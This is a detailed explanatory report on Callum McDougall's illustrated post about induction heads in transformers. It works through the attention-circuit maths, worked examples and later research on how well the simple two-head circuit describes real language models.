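# Callum McDougall's "Induction heads - illustrated": what it explains and how it is used to teach interpretability

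## What is the post, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Language models can continue a sequence that has appeared only once before in their input. Suppose a story includes a character called Ottoline Varga, and the word "Ottoline" appears again several pages later. A model can give "Varga" a high probability as the next word because the pair occurred earlier in the story, even if nothing in its training data links the two names. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced this behaviour in small models to a component they named the induction head. After a sequence A B ... A, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. It depends on a component in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, and the two together make up the induction circuit.

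"Induction heads - illustrated", which Callum McDougall published on the forum LessWrong on 2 January 2023, uses diagrams to explain the induction-head circuit. The post belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. A slightly longer version on McDougall's personal website adds some mathematical detail and advice on how to find the circuit in a real model, while the LessWrong version concentrates on intuition. The LessWrong version assembles one large diagram piece by piece, but McDougall also put the finished diagram near the top because he thought some readers would get most of the value from it alone.

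McDougall illustrated induction heads because people can easily feel that they understand them and then be unable to explain the details. He meant the post partly as a companion to other material, for reference while explaining the circuit to someone, and was unsure how well it would work on its own. He wrote for readers who already knew how a transformer is built and understood the core ideas of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which is a lot to expect of a newcomer.

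McDougall writes in his forum profile that he founded ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and now does interpretability research at DeepMind. Induction heads came up again in his work at Anthropic. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), an informal research update, Jermyn, Lindsey, McDougall and nine colleagues broke the attention layers of an 18-layer model into simpler learned units. The units that performed induction relied mainly on induction heads the team already knew about.

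### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens. The A and B in the post each stand for a single token, so the example of Ottoline Varga is slightly simplified, because a rare surname would probably take up several.

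At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Its length varies from model to model. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* says that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 768 numbers at each position and 12 layers. The vector starts as the sum of an embedding that represents the token and a positional embedding that represents its place in the text. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron, a simple network that processes each position separately). Both parts read the vector and add their results back into it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities.

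The vector at position 10 is used to predict token 11, and it can depend only on tokens 1 to 10. Only the attention layers move information from one position to another. When "Ottoline" appears again in the story, the vector at that position starts with no information about "Varga", so attention has to bring the surname over from the earlier passage.

Every layer adds to the same vector, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the contributions can stay separate. A single head handles far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has, so different heads can write in different directions, and a later layer can read one direction while ignoring the rest. What a layer has written stays unless another layer removes it. This is why McDougall recommends some linear algebra, in particular orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions at right angles to each other) and the rank of a matrix, which is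 the number of independent directions its output can take.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. GPT-2 Small has twelve heads in each layer. The heads in a layer run in parallel without affecting one another, and each adds its output to the residual stream.

McDougall later illustrated attention in his May 2023 post *An Analogy for Understanding Transformers*. People stand in a line, each holding one word and trying to guess the word held by the person in front. They can shout questions to everyone behind them. A query is a question, the keys determine who answers it, and the values are the answers. He cautioned that the analogy is meant to build intuition, and that he was not claiming transformers process text as human minds do.

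In the model itself, queries, keys and values are vectors, and the head obtains them by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. The post follows the notation of TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting and editing the internal activations of language models, in which vectors stand to the left of the matrices. If v_i is the residual stream at position i, and the superscript T marks a transpose (here, a column of numbers written as a row), then:

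- the query at position i is v_i^T W_Q
- the key at position j is v_j^T W_K
- the value at position j is v_j^T W_V

In GPT-2 Small each of these has 64 numbers. The head compares position i with an earlier position j by taking the dot product of the query and the key, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The two weight matrices always appear together in this calculation, so one can merge them:

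W_QK = W_Q W_K^T

score(i, j) = v_i^T W_QK v_j

W_QK, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. McDougall describes v_i^T W_QK v_j as the attention from token i to token j, though strictly it is a raw score. The head applies softmax to the scores for all available positions, which gives weights that add up to one. A head must therefore attend somewhere even when no position is useful. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, an induction head with no earlier match attended to a special token at the start of the text and had no effect.

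The other half of the head determines what it copies. A fourth matrix, W_O, turns the 64 numbers of the value back into a vector of the residual stream's size, and again the two matrices merge:

W_OV = W_V W_O

This is the OV circuit. If the head attends fully to position j, it adds v_j^T W_OV to the residual stream at position i, and if it spreads its attention over several positions, it adds a weighted sum of such vectors. In GPT-2 Small, the merged matrices W_QK and W_OV are both 768 by 768 but have a rank of at most 64, because each maps through the head's 64-dimensional space. The merged matrices are useful for analysis, though running a model with them would waste a great deal of computation. They describe what the head does to the residual stream, whereas the individual numbers in a query or a key have no fixed meaning.

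A head computes where to attend separately from what to copy, which can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep ... in" and "bay" more likely after "keep ... at". In both cases the head attends to "keep", and its output then depends only on that word, so it also makes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues write the matrices in the opposite order from McDougall's post because they put vectors on the right. They also use "QK circuit" for a larger product, which includes the embedding matrix W_E and so relates tokens to tokens. McDougall follows Nanda in calling that product a full circuit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full circuit has about 2.5 billion entries.

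### Composition

The last item that the post takes for granted is composition, in which a later head uses what an earlier head has written. Say that x_j is the residual stream at position j before the first layer, and that a head in that layer adds h_j to it. A head in the second layer then computes its key from the sum:

(x_j + h_j)^T W_K = x_j^T W_K + h_j^T W_K

When the second term matters, the two heads are K-composing, which means the earlier head has changed the key at position j that a later query is compared with. In Q-composition the earlier head's output enters the query, and in V-composition it enters the value. K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes only what it moves. Elhage and colleagues treat two V-composed heads as a single "virtual" head with its own attention pattern. The post's main diagram relies on K-composition.

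### What the two Anthropic papers found

Elhage and colleagues worked with very small transformers that had attention layers but no MLP layers. With no layers, such a model can only predict the next token from the current one. With one layer, it also learns patterns like "keep ... in mind", which they call skip-trigrams. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model used much of their capacity for copying, but they did so crudely, copying an earlier token to places where the statistics of the training data made it plausible. This helps little with Ottoline Varga, because the training data contain no such statistics for that name.

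Induction heads appeared only in models with two or more layers. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, the only significant composition was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. To check that these second-layer heads performed induction, the team gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others does not help on such text, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The team also tested whether the heads' weight matrices matched identical tokens and copied attended tokens, and the induction heads stood out on both tests.

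In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues asked how much this mechanism matters for in-context learning in larger models. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better, with no change to its weights. They measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. MLP layers make weights much harder to interpret, so Olsson and colleagues also defined induction heads by behaviour alone. When a sequence of random tokens is repeated, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely.

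"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, with six lines of evidence drawn from 34 transformers.

The most striking evidence is that in-context learning jumped during the same period of training in which induction heads formed. This happened early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in every model with more than one layer. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token went from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better over this period at finishing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because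 every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

Timing alone could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it, in a proportion learned during training, which gives a model the effect of a previous-token head without needing one. One-layer models, which otherwise never show the jump, now showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the most direct test, ablation, they removed individual heads from a trained model and measured how much worse it performed. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

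The other three arguments are about whether the finding extends to large models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the team found heads that met the definition of an induction head and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another sorted invented phrases such as "purple frog" into categories, with about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. The second argument is that the mechanism, which finds an earlier match and copies what followed, should improve prediction as the text gets longer and could in principle match meanings as well as exact tokens. The last argument is that the measurements looked alike in small and large models, with no visible point at which a different mechanism took over.

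Olsson and colleagues graded the strength of their own case as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The right-hand column is weaker mainly because the team had no ablations for its full-scale models. For the large ones, it also had only about 15 snapshots from all of training, too few to determine the timing precisely. McDougall is similarly cautious in his introduction, citing "some evidence" that induction heads "might" be responsible for most in-context learning. The rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues took most seriously is that the jump marks when a model learns to compose heads at all. Large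 models have many more heads than small ones, and other kinds of composition could form at the same time and account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

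## How does the post explain an induction head, step by step?

McDougall's main diagram follows a repeated sequence through two attention layers, with the previous-token head in layer 0 and the induction head in layer 1. A text of four tokens, A B C A, at positions 0 to 3, is enough to show every step. The circuit should predict B after the second A. This example is invented for this report and is not from the post.

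Suppose the residual stream at position j has separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token and the predicted token, with contents c_j, p_j and y_j. The vectors for A, B and C have length 1 and are at right angles, so the dot product of two of them is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Before layer 0, only the current-token subspace contains anything. This setup is tidier than a real model. When a reader asked whether one head could store several kinds of information, McDougall replied that separate subspaces are the simplest way to do it, but that transformers also seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

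### From "I follow A" to B

In layer 0, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the earlier position's current token into the later position's previous-token subspace, so p_j = c_(j−1). At position 1 it writes A, which marks the token there as following A.

In layer 1, the induction head computes its query from the current token and its keys from the previous-token subspace. With a strength of 5, the score is:

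score(i, j) = 5 (c_i · p_j) = 5 (c_i · c_(j−1))

The query at position 3 is A, and the only key that matches it is the one at position 1.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | A | B | C | A |
| Previous token, written in layer 0 | none | A | B | C |
| Score from position 3 in layer 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight after softmax | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

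The weight on position 1 is e^5/(e^5 + 3), or about 148.4/151.4. The OV circuit then reads the current token at each attended position and writes it into the predicted-token subspace at position 3:

y_3 = 0.980 B + 0.013 A + 0.007 C

The unembedding turns this into logits, and B gets the highest one.

This is K-composition, because the output of the layer 0 head enters the keys of the layer 1 head. Elhage and colleagues describe taking the key from the token one place back as the central trick of induction heads. Nanda points out that the key at position 1 depends only on A and the value only on B, which is why the circuit can work for any pair of tokens.

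Position 0 can attend only to itself, so the previous-token head would copy A there and create a false match for the second A. The example therefore assumes that the head writes nothing at that position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-constructed transformer weights, makes a similar exception in one construction, using a separate test to set the output at the first position to zero. A special token at the start of the text also removes the problem, because position 0 is then falsely labeled as following the start token, which does not match A.

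If the text were A B A C A, the final A would match the keys at both B and C. Each would get a weight of about 0.495, and the head would raise the logits of both. Nanda describes this as typical, although a head that attended only to the most recent match would also count as an induction head.

The circuit still works when the previous-token head is somewhat imprecise. Nanda gives the example of a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. In A B C A, the key at position 1 would then be 0.8 A + 0.2 B, which gets a score of 4. Position 3 would get a score of 1 because its key includes 0.2 of its own A. Position 1 would still receive about 0.92 of the attention.

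Focusing attention on the match is harder in long texts because softmax gives every position some weight. With 1,000 positions, if the match scores 5 and every other position scores 0, the match gets only about 13% of the attention. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives an upper limit of 2n e^(−γ) for the total error in the weights, where n is the number of positions and γ is the gap between the best score and the rest. The gap therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the error small. At 1,000 positions, a gap of 12 puts more than 99% of the attention on the match.

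Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model used K-composition with a single first-layer head, but a software bug had affected the diagram that showed this. In the corrected version, that head matters as much as before, and two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

### Why one layer is not enough

Without the layer 0 head, nothing at position 1 records which token came before it. In both A B C A and D B C A, position 1 contains only B and its position number, and position 3 contains only A and its position number. Any head therefore computes the same score between those two positions in both texts, although only A B C A gives a reason to predict B. A head could find the earlier A at position 0, but it could copy only A and the position number from there.

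Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their proof uses a puzzle in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least k bits.

The puzzle becomes an induction task if Alice's bits fill every second position and Bob fills the positions in front of them. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and another question mark ends the text. If Alice has 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?, and the correct continuation is 1. In a one-layer transformer, each position contributes separately to a head's output, so Alice can add up her own tokens' contributions and send Bob only the totals, which he can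 use to work out the model's answer. The number of bits she sends is proportional to h × m × p, where h is the number of heads, m the size of the residual stream and p the number of bits of precision. This product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. In a two-layer transformer, h and m can stay constant while p grows with the logarithm of the length.

The theorem shows how the required size grows, but it does not rule out a one-layer model of ordinary size doing the task on a text of ordinary length. For a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, multiplying the three figures gives about 147,000, far more than the 2,048 tokens that Elhage and colleagues' models could read. The evidence that one-layer models fail in practice comes from experiments. Besides Elhage and colleagues' results, Sanford and colleagues cite Bietti and colleagues, who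 had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each can form an induction head, even without MLP layers. In its construction, the first layer stores the previous token beside the current one, which doesn't require comparing the content of tokens. The second layer then compares content and doesn't need positions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to heads that match the last k tokens instead of one. It proves that two layers suffice for any k on Markov chains, which are random sequences where each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens.

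### How the previous-token head finds its target

The layer 0 head has to attend to the previous position whatever the tokens are, so it relies on positional embeddings. McDougall describes the calculation as subtracting one from the positional embedding, and calls this a "rotation". The word fits because positional embeddings often consist of sine and cosine waves, either by design or because the model learns something similar.

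Take a single pair of waves, with position n at the point (cos ωn, sin ωn) on a circle. Going back one token means turning by the angle ω. The head's QK circuit can turn the query's position back by one step and compare the result with the position of each key. With a strength of 5, this gives:

score(i, j) = 5 cos(ω(i − 1 − j))

If ω is 90 degrees, the scores from position 3 to positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −5, 0, 5 and 0, so position 2 gets about 99% of the attention.

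One pair of waves is not enough for a longer text, because at 90 degrees per token, position 4 falls on the same point as position 0. A slower wave takes longer to repeat, but it makes neighbours hard to tell apart. At one degree per token, the cosine is 1 for the correct position and 0.99985 for its neighbours. Positional embeddings therefore combine waves of many speeds.

A rotation is one way to do this. *The Transformer Cookbook* also describes a head that stores j and j² at each position and computes the score 2(i − 1)j − j², which is highest at j = i − 1. When i = 3, the scores for positions 0 to 3 are 0, 3, 4 and 3. The highest score leads the next highest by 1 at any sequence length, and larger weights can multiply that lead.

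Rotary embeddings, a popular alternative, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position just before the model compares them, instead of adding a positional vector to the residual stream. Position then affects their dot product only through the distance between them. To attend one place back, a head needs a query that starts one step of rotation behind the key, so that the two line up when j = i − 1. The rest of the K-composition circuit can stay the same, because the previous-token head copies a token and the induction head compares tokens. Nanda notes that GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which use rotary embeddings, rotate only a quarter of the numbers in each query and key, leaving the rest free for comparing content at any distance.

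### The version with Q-composition

The post ends with a second diagram, in which Q-composition produces the same result by moving a position instead of a token. Nanda calls this pointer arithmetic, after pointers in programming languages like C, which are variables that store the location of another variable.

In A B C A, the layer 0 head is now a duplicate-token head, which attends from the second A to the first. The token at position 3 matches itself just as strongly as it matches the token at position 0, so the head needs a second term that lowers the score when the two positions are the same. If a matching token adds 5 and being at the same position subtracts 5, position 0 scores 5 and the others score 0, so position 0 again gets a weight of 0.98. The OV circuit copies the positional embedding from position 0 to position 3, which now contains the information "A also occurred at position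 0".

The layer 1 head builds its query from that information and rotates the query one step forward, from position 0 to position 1. With the same 90-degree waves and a strength of 5, position 1 gets about 98% of the attention, and the head copies B into the prediction as before.

| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 head attends | from position 1 to position 0 | from position 3 to position 0 |
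| It carries | the token A | the position 0 |
| Layer 1 query at position 3 | "A" | "position 0, plus one" |
| Matching key at position 1 | "I follow A" | "position 1" |

With K-composition, the model writes the label at position 1 before the second A arrives, whereas neither head can perform its step until the second A arrives in Q-composition.

McDougall writes that the Q-composition version seems to form less easily, because the model has to move positional information between tokens and then calculate with it. He adds that much of this depends on the architecture, and he gives no measurements. The results of Elhage and colleagues don't show which version forms more easily either, because their models could not use this pointer arithmetic. Nanda reports that models with learned absolute positional embeddings, such as GPT-2, have more trouble forming induction heads of any kind. He guesses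 that having two possible solutions weakens the training signal for each.

The obstacle in Elhage and colleagues' models was their positional embedding method, which is similar to the "shortformer" embeddings available in TransformerLens. The model adds the positional embedding to the input for queries and keys, but leaves it out of the residual stream and the input for values. A previous-token head still works, because it uses position only to decide where to attend. A duplicate-token head can still find the first A, but the value there contains no position to copy. Rotary embeddings have the same effect. According to a set of exercises in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, in which readers write out the weights for both versions by hand, this is why models with rotary embeddings need the previous-token version.

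A model could get around this by computing positions itself. A head can attend only to the current and earlier positions, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 1/3 at position 2 and 1/4 at position 3. A later head could use that fraction to identify the position. This method would need at least one more layer, because the position has to be in the residual stream before the duplicate-token head can copy it. McDougall knew of no evidence that any model forms induction heads this way.

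### The notation, and what the diagram adds

McDougall chose the TransformerLens notation because he hoped to help people working with the library. This notation compares with that of the 2021 paper as follows.

| | The post | Elhage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Query | v^T W_Q | W_Q x |
| Shape of W_Q with 768 dimensions and 64-number queries | 768 by 64 | 64 by 768 |
| W_QK | W_Q W_K^T | W_Q^T W_K |
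| W_OV | W_V W_O | W_O W_V |
| "QK circuit" | W_QK | W_E^T W_QK W_E |
| Name for the product that includes the embeddings | full QK circuit | QK circuit |

Nanda's glossary can mislead readers here because it mixes conventions. It uses the post's names and generally puts matrices on the right, but it gives W_QK in the paper's form, W_Q^T W_K. With the TransformerLens shapes, that product is a 64-by-64 matrix, which cannot act on the residual stream. Checking the shapes is the quickest way to tell which convention a formula follows.

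Elhage and colleagues write the core of the K-composition circuit as a single term, Id ⊗ A ⊗ W. Id keeps the query at its own position, A is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which brings in information from one position back on the key side, and W compares the two tokens. The term is exact, and researchers can test it against a model's weights. McDougall's diagram shows a beginner where each piece of information is after each layer, which the term does not. He said in a comment under the tutorial *Excalidraw* that he drew the diagram in Excalidraw, an online whiteboard.

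A plot of the induction head's attention would also leave out half of the circuit, because it would show position 3 attending to position 1 but not that the A at position 0 is the reason. Elhage and colleagues suggest that methods which measure a token's importance by making tiny changes could miss this too. In the example, removing "I follow A" from the key would cut the weight on position 1 from 0.98 to 0.25, but lowering the score from 5 to 4.9 would cut the weight by only about 0.002.

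It is easy to get the order of the steps wrong when describing them in words. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a course chapter that recommends McDougall's walkthrough, says that the previous-token head looks back "to find where a certain token has appeared before" and recalls that "sat" followed "cat". In fact, the induction head does this. The previous-token head only writes "cat" at the position of the first "sat", before the second "cat" appears.

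## How well does the diagram describe real language models?

Anthropic's two papers define induction heads differently, as Alexandre Variengien pointed out in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post of March 2023. Elhage and colleagues describe a mechanism, the two-head circuit in McDougall's diagram, which they found in a two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues count any head that shows a particular behaviour, whatever computation produces it. A head in a large model can therefore meet the second definition even if nobody has worked out how it finds its target.

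The behavioural test on repeated random tokens produces two scores. For one of them, the prefix-matching score, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token in the second half, they measured how strongly a head attended to the token that followed the same token in the first half, then averaged the results. A perfect induction head would score 1. In the version of the test in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a random head would score about 0.011, and the best heads in eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978.

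A second score, for copying, measures how much the head's output raises the logit of the attended token compared with other tokens. A head can score high on one measure and low on the other. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, got worse results with a score based on attention alone.

The test gives little information about ordinary text because repetition is almost the only pattern in random tokens. In ordinary text, a head may do something more complicated and use induction only when all other patterns are absent. Variengien gives an example from GPT-2 Small, where one group of heads copies the name "Mary" into the prediction for a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Two of these heads are in the top 10% on both scores, but so are two heads in earlier layers that instead help the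 later heads avoid "John". The test can also miss heads, as Variengien reported that some in GPT-2 Small depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores.

His main worry was an argument that changes the definition of "induction head" halfway through. It starts from the claim that induction heads are a circuit researchers understand, then adds the claim that they may account for most in-context learning. The first claim is about the mechanism in a tiny model, while the second is about heads that Olsson and colleagues had identified by behaviour. Combining the claims suggests that researchers know how the important heads in large models work, which neither paper had shown.

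McDougall's introduction makes this switch when it calls induction heads "a well-studied and understood circuit in transformers" and then says that they are present in large models and might be the mechanism for most in-context learning there. McDougall doesn't warn readers that the heads in large models may not work as his diagram shows. Nanda's glossary avoids the problem by using "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for the behaviour.

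### Testing the circuit in a two-layer model

According to experiments by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the simple circuit is incomplete even in a two-layer model. Redwood's method, causal scrubbing, tests a claim about which information matters to a model's predictions. The researchers run the model on one text, but replace the inputs to the parts that supposedly don't matter with inputs from an unrelated text. If the claim is right, the model should predict as well as before.

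The model had eight heads in each layer and no MLPs. The researchers tested the model's predictions only after tokens for which induction is often useful. Giving the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and they measured how much of this difference each hypothesis could recover.

In the simple circuit, the induction head's query and value come directly from the token embeddings, and its key comes only from the previous-token head. This hypothesis recovered just 35%. The researchers then allowed more information through in steps, and each row below adds to the one above. The middle columns show the results from restricting only one of the head's inputs.

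| What the induction heads can use | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other layer 0 heads, with their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Layer 0 heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Some exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

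Some of the paths the simple circuit missed carried information it already included. The induction head uses the current token in its query, and three layer 0 heads often attended to earlier copies of that token. A copy has the same embedding as the original, so these heads only add another version of the current token.

Other additions change the algorithm. With three tokens available, the induction head can attend more strongly to a place where two tokens match than to a place where only one does. The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

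The measure behind the 35% figure can go below zero or above 100%, so the figure is not the proportion of the head's work that the diagram explains. Some of the Anthropic researchers behind the 2022 paper guessed roughly the right result before they knew it. Variengien was unsure whether the simple account was mostly true but missing details, or covered only a small part of what the heads do. Christopher Olah, who worked on both Anthropic papers, thinks that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, though he based this on looking informally at many examples. In his view, findings like Redwood's make the description of induction more precise and don't show that the heads do unrelated jobs.

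### Longer matches and competing matches

*Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tests whether a two-layer model matches more than one token. It uses random texts of the form A X B ... C X D ... A X. Both B and D have followed X, so the circuit in the diagram would raise their probabilities about equally, but the model gave B a probability of 0.065 on average and D 0.013. One layer 0 head spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, attending most to the token two places back, and the induction head seems to compare these mixtures as well as single tokens. The preference for B shrank as the shared stretch between A and B grew, and disappeared at the longest length tested.

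Heads in larger models also differ in how they choose among several matches. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to all of them about equally, and a third mostly to the first repetition. When the researchers scrambled the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. This variety may help explain why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) presents evidence that some induction heads specialise in long matches and others in short ones.

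### Too little room for exact copies

In the diagram, the induction head copies B exactly, whatever token B is. A real head may be too small for this. A value vector in GPT-2 Small has 64 numbers, so at most 64 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary could have value vectors at right angles to one another. More tokens fit if their vectors overlap, but then the copy is only approximate. If the vectors pointed in random directions, a typical token's nearest neighbour would have a dot product of about 0.5 with it, compared with 1 for the token itself.

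A 2023 critique describes two ways a model might handle this. In the first, B takes up only part of the residual stream at its position, and the previous-token head writes a compressed copy of A into the rest. The induction head uses A only for matching, so a rough copy of A is enough, but the compressed copy of B must still identify one token from the whole vocabulary.

In the second, the previous-token head writes A with its sign reversed on top of B, which leaves B − A. The induction head uses this vector as both key and value. At the last position, where the residual stream already contains A, the copied vector gives the right answer:

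(B − A) + A = B

This version doesn't need separate subspaces for A and B. But A has to be copied twice with little error, or it won't cancel.

Neither hypothesis fitted the results well. The experiment used a two-layer model of Nanda's whose heads have only 32 dimensions. It compared the odds of B after a random text containing A B with the odds of B after the same text in shuffled order. Induction worked for almost every token, but much better for some than for others. Under the first hypothesis, the strength of induction should vary more with B than with A, but it varied about equally with both.

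Induction also raised the odds of tokens whose vectors were close to B's, by roughly half as much as it did for B, as expected from an approximate copy. However, the effect dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbour and then only slightly more by the fifteenth, so something else probably makes B stand out.

### Looser matching in larger models

In larger models, induction heads often match more than identical tokens. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, Anthropic's interactive tool for examining attention heads, to find induction heads throughout the layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, an older, smaller Anthropic model. Heads in early layers often copied after a literal match, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. Some matched words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

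One head responded to rhyme. At the end of a line of verse that finished with "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. Luger and colleagues broke down the head's attention score into pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties. The most important pair matched a vowel sound at the end of a line (the query) with a line break after an "ee" sound (the key). The head copied in the usual way, reading "the current token is a line break" and writing "predict a line break".

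The example fits the diagram with one change. Where the head in the A B C A example compared the whole tokens c_i and c_(j−1), the rhyming head compares only one property of them:

score(i, j) is proportional to f(c_i) · f(c_(j−1))

Here f stands for the vowel sound. In other heads, it could be a word's meaning or its place in a list. An induction score that counts only exact repeats will miss much of this behavior, as Luger and colleagues note about their own score.

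A head can also copy something more abstract than a token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguish token induction heads, which copy exact tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of whole words. To find concept induction heads, they used words that the tokenizer splits, such as "cardinals", which becomes "card" and "inals". They transplanted a head's output into another text and checked whether it raised the probability of the later piece as well as the next one. If it did, the head was probably copying the whole word.

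Removing token induction heads from the open model Llama-2-7b quickly made it unable to copy nonsense, while removing concept induction heads made it much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. It could still copy English words when only one kind was removed, presumably because the other kind was enough. With its 32 strongest token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

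### Do induction heads explain most in-context learning?

Later evidence supports McDougall's remark about in-context learning in one sense of the term but counts against it in another. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few examples of a task. For example, after "France: Paris, Peru: Lima, Kenya:", the model should answer "Nairobi", which it can't copy from the prompt.

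Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. If one averages the output of these heads over many prompts for a task and adds the average to the model's activations on a prompt with useless examples, the model can often still do the task. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads.

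Some heads do a bit of both, so Yin and Steinhardt also tried removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three further models.

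Induction heads might still be a stage on the way to few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that in Pythia, a family of open models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no induction heads had started out as function-vector heads.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether few-shot learning needs this stage. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair already seen in the text. This applied to 31.7% of the tokens, so training rewarded induction much less. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads.

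The new model did almost as well as the ordinary model on 34 few-shot tasks that copying can't solve in general, with an average accuracy of 19.5% against 20.6%. When the researchers made sure that the right answer didn't happen to appear among the examples in the prompt, the new model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models learned to do few-shot tasks at about the same point in training. Olsson and colleagues' measure jumped only in the ordinary model, which suggests that the jump mainly reflects copying. Some induction remained in the new model, so the experiment doesn't show that few-shot learning could develop without any.

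In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried instead to encourage induction by adding short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot learning did not reliably improve. Even so, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer did more harm than removing random heads. Their models had at most a billion parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more for few-shot learning in small models.

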